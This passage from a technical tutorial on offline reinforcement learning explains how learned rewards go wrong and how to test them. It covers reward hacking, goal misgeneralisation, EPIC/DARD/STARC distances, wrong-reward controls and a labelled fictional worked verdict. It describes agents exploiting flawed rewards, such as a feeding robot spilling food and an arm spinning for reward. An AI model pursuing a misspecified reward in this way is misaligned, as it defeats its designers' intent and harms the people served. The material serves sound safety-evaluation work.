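In other words, switching policies can raise the return under one reward and lower it under the other.

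One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward leaves out the kitchen, it never ranks two sets of cleaned rooms in the wrong order, although it ties some that the owner would distinguish. If it also leaves out the bedroom, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the latter. Here, leaving out rooms avoids such reversals only if the omitted rooms are together worth no more than the least valuable room that remains.

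This safety depends on the robot choosing among a fixed list of cleaning plans. If it can also choose at random, any pair of rewards is hackable unless both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. For example, a reward for deliveries gives 0 both to a robot that stands still and to one that drives around breaking things and never reaches the dock, but the designer prefers the first. If the destructive robot instead makes a delivery with a probability of 1%, its expected reward is higher than the idle robot's, but the designer still prefers the idle one if the damage matters enough. Whenever a reward gives two policies the same return but the designer prefers one, mixing a small chance of higher-reward behaviour into the other can produce a wrong ranking.

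Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. For a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable reward that ranks them differently from the true reward without rating them all the same. But the designer has to find that reward, and it may not be a simplified version of the true reward, one that only turns some preferences into ties. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee for only two policies, the best one for the repaired reward and a reference policy.

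Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict, since a single wrongly ranked pair makes two rewards hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, in which the learned reward must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions of a base policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the learned reward produces a policy that does worse than the base policy under the true reward. For an offline robot, the recorded behaviour is a natural base policy. A robot that takes the rough route then counts as hacking if it delivers fewer intact goods than the recorded robot did.

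In one version of Tien and colleagues' feeding task, the learned reward model had information about the spoon but not the food. The robot trained on this reward brought the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had all the relevant information. An agent with the same limited information succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the reward model's missing information caused the failure, rather than the policy's.

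*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes between changing what the agent is rewarded for and changing the environment to enforce a constraint. The designer of the delivery robot could redefine the goal set as "at the dock with intact cargo" or close the rough route. Closing the route works even if the robot can't detect damage, but it prevents only the damage caused by that route.

Redefining the goal set requires a record of the damage, and may require negative examples. If every goal example shows intact cargo, a neural network can fit the examples by checking only the robot's position. Position alone would no longer fit if the data included a negative example with the robot at the dock and the cargo broken. But the designer has to think of requiring intact cargo first, and a list of successes may not reveal that this requirement is missing.

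### Contexts with more than one meaning

Sometimes the instruction doesn't determine the goal set. Suppose the context is "deliver to the end of the corridor" and the only goal example is cell 6. The designer could mean that cell alone or either end. The example is consistent with any set of cells that includes cell 6, and there are $2^5 = 32$ such sets. Each correct label for another cell, positive or negative, halves that number, but more examples of cell 6 don't reduce it.

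*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result for agents in general. Suppose two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation but differ substantially elsewhere. An agent that competently pursues the wrong objective behaves perfectly during training, so even ideal training in those situations may produce it.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted a line or something yellow, and the training reward fits both goals.

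Adding examples can make the problem worse if the people who provide them use the same words for different goals. Suppose one person uses "the end of the corridor" for cell 1 and another uses it for cell 6. The combined data contain both cells, just as they would if either end were acceptable. CODA therefore sends the robot to the nearer end that it has learned to reach. If each person gives half the instructions from every starting position, the robot goes to the wrong end half the time. Including the speaker's identity in the context would resolve the conflict.

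The designer may have to resolve other ambiguities by answering questions. The most useful questions distinguish between goal sets that lead to different behaviour. From cells 4 and 5, the robot should go right whether the goal set is {6} or {1, 6}. From cells 2 and 3, it should go right if the goal set is {6}, but left if the goal set is {1, 6}, because cell 1 is nearer than cell 6.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested IMPEC, a method that automatically chooses comparisons for a person to make. It picks the recorded run whose rank would give the most information about the reward, and the person compares that run with others until it has a place in a sorted list. In some of the test tasks, the agent carries a glass of water whose ripples settle when the agent stops. In runs that go straight to the goal and stop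 there, calm water is as good a sign of success as the agent's position.

In a task with a lava barrier, IMPEC averaged a return of 17.7 over five training runs, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. The difference came mainly from how often the reward model learned the accidental goal. The evidence is modest, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and all methods did badly when the agent had to find a particular door. Choosing single comparisons by how informative they seemed averaged 13.3 on the lava task but did worse than ordinary preference learning on the simplest task (7.3 versus 12.9). The labels were also fairly free of noise, which matters because one wrong answer can misplace a trajectory in the ranked list.

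### How far pessimism helps

Pessimism can prevent a robot from exploiting a wrong reward if the exploit requires behaviour that isn't in the dataset. For example, Tien and colleagues' reaching arm got its high reward by spinning faster or slower than it ever did in the data, which a pessimistic offline learner would have had little reason to try. Li and colleagues prove a stronger result for datasets where every way of staying within the data in the long run is good and safe. Because pessimism gives the agent an incentive to stay within the data, it learns a near-optimal policy from any reward in a given class, even if the class doesn't include the true reward.

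A learner that is pessimistic only about unfamiliar actions would still stop in cell 3, because the recorded moves lead straight there. Lowering uncertain rewards, as PDS does, wouldn't help if all the predictors had learned the same accidental feature. Pessimism also can't rule out the rough route to the dock if the recorded robot often took it.

Attempts to keep an agent near the data can also fail. Tien and colleagues added a penalty, estimated by a learned discriminator, for visiting states unlike those in the reward model's training data. Performance got even worse, because the agent could exploit errors in the discriminator as well. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule that stops training before further optimisation can reduce the true return. The rule prevented this decline in every test, but the agent lost an average of 10% to 44% of the achievable reward,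 depending on the environment.

Pessimism can also hide a wrong reward until the data improve. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a reward model is biased, a better model of the environment can lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal more competently. Suppose the learned reward for a delivery is 1 at the dock and, by mistake, also 1 at the charger. The original three corridor runs contain no route to the charger, so a pessimistic robot delivers from every cell. Adding an unlabelled run 3-2-1 provides a route, and the robot now goes from cells 2 and 3 to the charger instead of the dock, although every new transition is correct.

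## Testing whether the reward captures the goal

A robot that delivers reliably may still have learned the wrong reward, because pessimism can hide the error. The designer can run six tests before using the policy. The first two test the reward, and the other four test the policy it produces. Together they cover the three requirements set out earlier: correct labels, correct ranking and an acceptable result.

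### Step one: check labels on successes and near misses

The designer sets aside some labelled states before training the reward model, then checks the model's predictions against those labels. Setting aside whole runs is best, because neighbouring camera frames are almost identical and a model trained on one frame could otherwise be tested on a near copy of it.

The test needs both successes and near misses, such as a robot one cell short of the dock or one at the dock with broken cargo. States chosen at random are mostly too easy, because a model that can distinguish a dock from an empty corridor may still fail to distinguish it from the parking space beside it.

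A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly wrong rewards when goals are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recorded states are goals, and a detector finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It marks 95 true goals and 0.02 × 9,900 = 198 false ones, so 95 of its 293 rewards, about 32%, are right. Its accuracy is 98%, but a detector that never flagged anything would reach 99%.

A balanced test set hides this problem. With 100 goals and 100 other states, the same detector would flag 95 true goals and 2 false ones, so 98% of its rewards would look right. The designer therefore has to measure the error rates on goals and on other states separately, then weight each by how often those states occur in the log. If the detector errs more often on near misses than on ordinary states, those two groups also need separate rates and weights.

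For 90% of the rewards to be right, this detector could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of non-goal states. To confirm such a low rate, the designer would need to test the detector on roughly 2,800 labelled non-goal states without a single error, because a detector that makes no mistakes on $n$ examples could still have a true error rate as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence).

CODA has no reward model to check, but its value function should stay below a known limit outside the goal set. A state there is at least one step from success, so its value can't exceed $\gamma$, and a higher estimate for a near miss is an error. At $\gamma = 0.99$, though, the margin is so small that ordinary approximation error could make near misses hard to distinguish from successes.

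This step can't show that the labels are right in states that the test set lacks. Skalse and colleagues object in their work on reward distances that a test set measures accuracy on one distribution of states, and optimising the reward moves the agent to another. The test also misses anything that the person who labelled it overlooked, which might include broken cargo.

### Step two: compare the reward with a trusted one

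Benchmarks come with a true reward, and a designer may have a trusted one in simulation. Subtracting this reward from the learned one state by state would exaggerate differences that don't change the optimal policy, such as positive rescaling or potential-based shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that ignores both.

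EPIC first converts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently from distributions that the designer chooses. Adding shaping to $R$ changes the terms on the right by amounts that cancel, so the standard form stays the same. The second stage calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

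$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Two rewards with different values can be at distance 0, so *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) recommends a pseudometric, which allows this.

If a reward depends only on the cell the robot enters, the conversion subtracts the same constant everywhere, so EPIC measures how well the two rewards correlate. The earlier predictor gives the dock a reward of 1 but mistakenly gives cell 3 a reward of 0.9. If the sample contains all six cells equally often, the predictor's distance from the true reward is 0.40. If the dock still makes up a sixth of the sample but cell 3 only a thousandth, the distance drops to 0.04, even though the robot stops in cell 3 in both cases.

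Gleave and colleagues built a reward, Mirage, to exploit this weakness. They tested it in a maze where a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near a state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared Mirage and four learned rewards with the true reward, using transitions from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

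| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations (states) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inferred from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
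| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |

The distance predicts the result well for the four learned rewards under any of the three samples, but for Mirage it shows a problem only under the mixture. The expert almost never goes near the false goal, so Mirage looks identical to the true reward on expert data. A designer whose offline log contains only competent runs would miss a false goal like this for the same reason.

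Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss from using the best policy for $R_2$ when $R_1$ is the true reward:

$$J_1(\pi_1^*) - J_1(\pi_2^*) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2).$$

The factor $K$ is another coverage ratio. For every transition, $K$ times its frequency in the sample must be at least the frequency with which either policy makes it at any time step. Even when $K$ is 1, its smallest possible value, the bound at a discount of 0.9 multiplies the distance by 160 times the size of the reward, so it is useful mainly as a guide to choosing the sample.

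EPIC's independent draws create a different problem. They pair states that no single action connects, such as cell 1 and cell 6, and ask the reward model to score the jump. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is inaccurate on such transitions because it never trained on them. Its distance, DARD, uses the environment's dynamics to choose more realistic next states:

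$$C_{\text{DARD}}(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ follows $s$ and $S''$ follows $s'$. The second stage is the same as in EPIC. The last term can still contain an impossible jump, because $S''$ need not follow $S'$. For the move from cell 4 to cell 5, $S'$ could be cell 3 and $S''$ cell 6. Skalse and colleagues construct two rewards that agree on every possible transition and still have a positive DARD distance. They also note that DARD has no proven bound on the loss.

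Their own family of distances, STARC, removes shaping and also ignores reward that moves between the possible outcomes of an action. One version uses the value function $V^\pi$ of any fixed policy $\pi$:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\big].$$

This is the advantage of action $a$, or how much better it is than what $\pi$ would do on average. Dividing by a norm $n$ removes the scale, and a second norm $m$ measures what is left:

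$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))} - \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right).$$

(A reward whose advantages are all zero stays at zero.) Two rewards are therefore close if they agree on which actions are better and on the relative sizes of the differences.

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with the loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the usual norms. The choice of norm matters a good deal, since one combination lowered the correlation to 0.052 for EPIC's standard form.

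Estimates from samples are harder to interpret. In a simulated task where an arm reaches for a target, the STARC distance between two equivalent rewards should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. This order is right, so the method can rank several candidate rewards, but a designer who saw only the 0.90 might reject a perfect reward.

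STARC also requires information about where actions lead. Skalse and colleagues consider this a minor limitation because an agent can normally sample transitions by acting. In offline learning, the designer has to rely on recorded actions or a learned model of the dynamics instead. EPIC doesn't require the dynamics, so it is more practical if the robot will later move to a different building.

When there are several contexts, the designer should calculate a separate distance for each, because a pooled distance can look good even when one rare context is completely wrong.

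When no trusted reward is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained on different data or with different methods, and looking for clusters of similar rewards. They expect that larger clusters are more likely to be correct. A large cluster is weak evidence, though, because several models can learn the same accidental feature.

### Step three: train with wrong rewards as a control

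The most informative control is to replace the learned reward with a deliberately wrong one, train again on the same transitions, and check whether the policy gets worse. Li and colleagues did this on a large scale with three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

They used the Decision Transformer and four other learners: ATAC and PSPI, which have proven guarantees of pessimism, and IQL and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which are popular in practice. The data came from 15 D4RL datasets of simulated hopping, walking and running, and 15 Meta-World tasks for a robot arm. Each result is the average of ten training runs. The table shows some of the D4RL scores.

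| Data and learner | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium (ATAC) | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| Hopper, random (ATAC) | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 | 3.6 |
| Hopper, many policies (ATAC) | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 26.7 |
| Hopper, many policies (IQL) | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 26.7 |
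| Walker, medium (CQL) | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 | 68.1 |
| Walker, expert (IQL) | 110.9 | 111.0 | 108.4 | 103.0 | 108.3 | 108.3 |
| Cheetah, medium and expert (ATAC) | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 67.9 |

On the medium hopper data, ATAC does better with any of the wrong rewards than with the true one. Imitation scores only 53.3 on this data, so it doesn't explain the result.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to the learner's pessimism combined with bias in the data. A sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as if it were maximising whatever reward it has under the constraint of staying within the recorded states and actions for as long as possible. In the hopper data, a recording stops when the robot falls, so the robot can stay within the data for a long time only by not falling. In most of these datasets, longer runs also have higher scores. Expert data have a similar bias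 because almost any behaviour that stays within them is good.

The bias also occurs in goal-reaching data. Suppose the log contains the runs 3-2 and 3-4-5-6, and the dock has a marker that ends the episode. Nothing in the log follows cell 2, so a strongly pessimistic learner gives it a low value. The dock avoids this because the learner treats the marker as the end of the episode. The robot therefore delivers from cell 3 even if every reward is zero. Such markers reveal the goal, which is a good reason to remove them before a test, as Fan and colleagues did for CODA.

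Li and colleagues kept the markers in Meta-World and changed the environment so that episodes ended on success. On a task where an arm inserts a peg, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and between 83% and 92% with the wrong ones. IQL succeeded 60% of the time with the true reward and 61% with zero rewards, but only 11% with negated ones. According to Li and colleagues, the original environment generally has no such bias because all its episodes have the same length.

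The effect weakens or disappears when there are many ways to stay within the data. The hopper dataset from many policies contains both good and bad ways of staying upright, and ATAC's score drops from 99.4 to between 48.1 and 77.2 when the reward is wrong. All the cheetah runs last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate their quality. On the mixture of medium and expert cheetah data, ATAC with wrong rewards scores about half what it does with the true reward, and lower than imitation.

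The third column of the table is needed to interpret the others, because Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which the hopper or walker falls whenever they used a wrong reward. Falling would otherwise have counted as staying within the data. On the random hopper data, this change alone raises ATAC's score with the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8, so most of the apparent benefit of zero or random rewards comes from the missing falls. On the walker, removing the falls lowers CQL's score with the true reward from 81.4 to 2.1, about the same as the 2.0 it scores with zero rewards, so the low score with zeros is not evidence that CQL needs the right reward. A fair control has to change only the reward and keep the transitions and markers the same.

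The test should also keep the learner's settings the same across rewards. Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, by scoring policies with the true reward. Their results with wrong rewards therefore show what is possible with good tuning, but a designer without the true reward couldn't tune the learner this way.

To express the strength of the bias as a number, Li and colleagues compare the best achievable return $J^*$ with the worst result from the three wrong rewards:

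$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}}.$$

With $J^* = 100$, ATAC's scores give about 12 for the medium hopper data and 1.7 for the mixed cheetah data. The higher the number, the weaker the evidence a good policy on that dataset provides about its reward. The data from the 3D game in the TROFI experiments can also hardly test a reward.

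A high score alone doesn't validate a reward. If the wrong rewards score almost as well as the learned one, the data determine the behaviour, and the designer needs another dataset or test. If they score much worse, the learned reward contributes to the score, but it could still encode the wrong goal in situations the test doesn't include.

### Step four: change the context and keep the start

A policy trained for several contexts may ignore the context. To detect this, the designer starts the robot in the same state several times and changes only the instruction. From cell 3, "deliver to the dock" should send it right and "return to the charger" should send it left.

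A robot that ignores its instructions can still have a high average success rate. If nine in ten test instructions name the dock, a robot that always goes to the dock succeeds 90% of the time. The designer should instead record where the robot ends up under each instruction, using the same set of starting states for all of them. It also helps to include two wordings of the same instruction, which should lead to the same place.

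The designer can run part of this test without a robot, by feeding recorded states to the policy under both contexts and comparing the actions it chooses. The designer can also check, without a robot, that the reward for cell 6 changes from 1 to 0 when the instruction changes from dock to charger. Swapping contexts is especially useful for CODA and goal prediction, whose training data contain the contexts explicitly.

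The test works only with goals that the data connect to the chosen start. The original corridor log, for example, has no route from cell 3 to the charger, so the robot could behave the same way under both instructions even if the reward were correct.

A robot can also pass the test for the wrong reason, because it has learned "right end" and "left end" instead of "dock" and "charger". To rule this out, the designer has to keep the instruction fixed and move the objects. This kind of change exposes goal misgeneralisation.

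An error-free result is weaker evidence when it comes from fewer starts. After 20 starts without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence.

### Step five: compare with an oracle reward in simulation

In simulation, the designer can train a second policy on the oracle reward, using the same transitions, learner, settings and number of training runs. The designer then uses the oracle reward to evaluate both policies.

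If the policies trained on the learned and oracle rewards both do badly, the data or the learner is probably the bottleneck. Comparing the two avoids what Gleave and colleagues call a false negative, where a correct reward is blamed for poor optimisation. If only the oracle policy does well, the learned reward is the likely cause, either because it is wrong or because it is harder to learn from. If the policy trained on the learned reward does better, that reward may be easier to learn from, as with CODA's larger share of successes.

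Performance can still be equal when the learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, so the test does not reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

The designer should therefore also change the simulation, for instance by blocking the usual goal or moving a wall, and train both policies again. In one of Gleave and colleagues' grid worlds, two rewards have the same best policy when every move succeeds. When the agent can slip, the best policy for one of them takes a detour around a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, so the designer can detect the difference without retraining.

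Training a new policy from scratch is also important. In the maze experiment, each of the two rewards inferred from demonstrations was learned alongside a policy. Those policies did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards seem to have been reasonable only on the routes that the original policies took.

To test whether the two rewards rank policies the same way, the designer can run a varied set of policies, including poor ones, and compare their returns under each reward. All runs should begin in the same state, because shaping adds a different amount to the return for each starting state. For this reason, a distance based on the correlation of returns that Gleave and colleagues tested put two equivalent rewards 0.56 apart.

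A simulator's oracle reward measures only what its code checks. If the code checks the robot's position but not the condition of its cargo, both policies can get perfect scores while delivering broken goods.

### Step six: examine where the trained policy goes

The last step is to check the labels again, this time in the states that the trained policy visits. Errors in these states matter most, because training favours states whose rewards are overestimated. With the detector from step one, a robot that heads for the nearest flagged state could easily end up at a false goal, since the log contains two false goals for every true one.

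The designer runs the policy in simulation, or slowly and under supervision on the real robot, and collects the states with the highest predicted rewards. A person then labels these states without seeing the predictions. After correcting the reward, the designer has to train a new policy and repeat the check, because the new policy may reveal a different error.

Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats the reward as a black box is informative only about the transitions it includes. If the test finds no problems, that result therefore applies only to the starting states, building and policy tested.

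If running the policy is too dangerous, the designer may turn to off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's return from old data. One way is to reweight whole runs, as described earlier. For $n$ recorded runs, a new policy $\pi$ and the recorded policy $\pi_D$, the estimate is

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\pi_D(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}\right) G_i,$$

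where $G_i$ is the return of run $i$. Suppose the recorded robot chose left or right at random and the new policy always goes right. A run of five moves has a weight of $2^5 = 32$ if every move was to the right, and 0 otherwise, so only about one run in 32 counts. With 20 moves, it would be one in a million.

A second approach uses Bellman backups to estimate the Q-function of the new policy. It can combine parts of different runs, so it works better on long tasks. But where the data don't include the actions the new policy would take, the estimate depends on how a neural network generalises. A learned simulator has the same weakness. Off-policy evaluation is thus most reliable when the new policy differs little from the recorded behaviour, which is also when evaluation is least needed.

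If the returns $G_i$ come from the learned reward, off-policy evaluation estimates the learned return. For the robot that stops in cell 3, even a perfect estimate would be 0.729, while the true return is 0. To test the reward as well as the policy, the designer needs trusted labels for the recorded runs.

### A worked verdict on fictional results

The following results are fictional. A designer trained a delivery robot on a learned reward for two contexts, "deliver to the dock" and "return to the charger", and tested it in a simulator. Success rates come from 100 attempts per context, with the same starting states.

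| Step | Fictional test | Dock | Charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Held-out successes recognised | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| 1 | Nearby non-goal states wrongly flagged | 2 of 5,000 | 2 of 5,000 |
| 2 | EPIC distance from the simulator's reward | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 3 | Success with the best of three wrong rewards | 92% | 3% |
| 4 | Success with the learned reward | 93% | 41% |
| 5 | Success with the oracle reward | 94% | 88% |
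| 6 | Flagged stopping places that are real goals | 93 of 94 | 41 of 93 |

The robot's results lead to a different verdict for each context, which its overall success rate can hide. If nine in ten instructions name the dock, the overall rate is 88%, which might look good enough.

The charger reward fails. The oracle policy reaches the charger 88% of the time, so the data contain usable routes and the learner can find them. In step six, the other 52 flagged stopping places are all at the dock. The reward model scores the dock as a charger, so the robot goes to whichever is nearer. Step one missed this because all the non-goal states in the charger test came from the area around the charger. The designer should add dock states as negative examples for the charger context, retrain the reward and the policy, and start again from step one.

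The dock policy is acceptable in this simulator, but its success is only weak evidence that the reward is right, because a policy trained on a wrong reward does almost as well. The dock reward's low error rate and small distance from the simulator's reward are better evidence. The designer could reasonably move on to supervised trials of dock deliveries, with a person checking the cargo, and should repeat the tests if the log gains new routes or the building changes.
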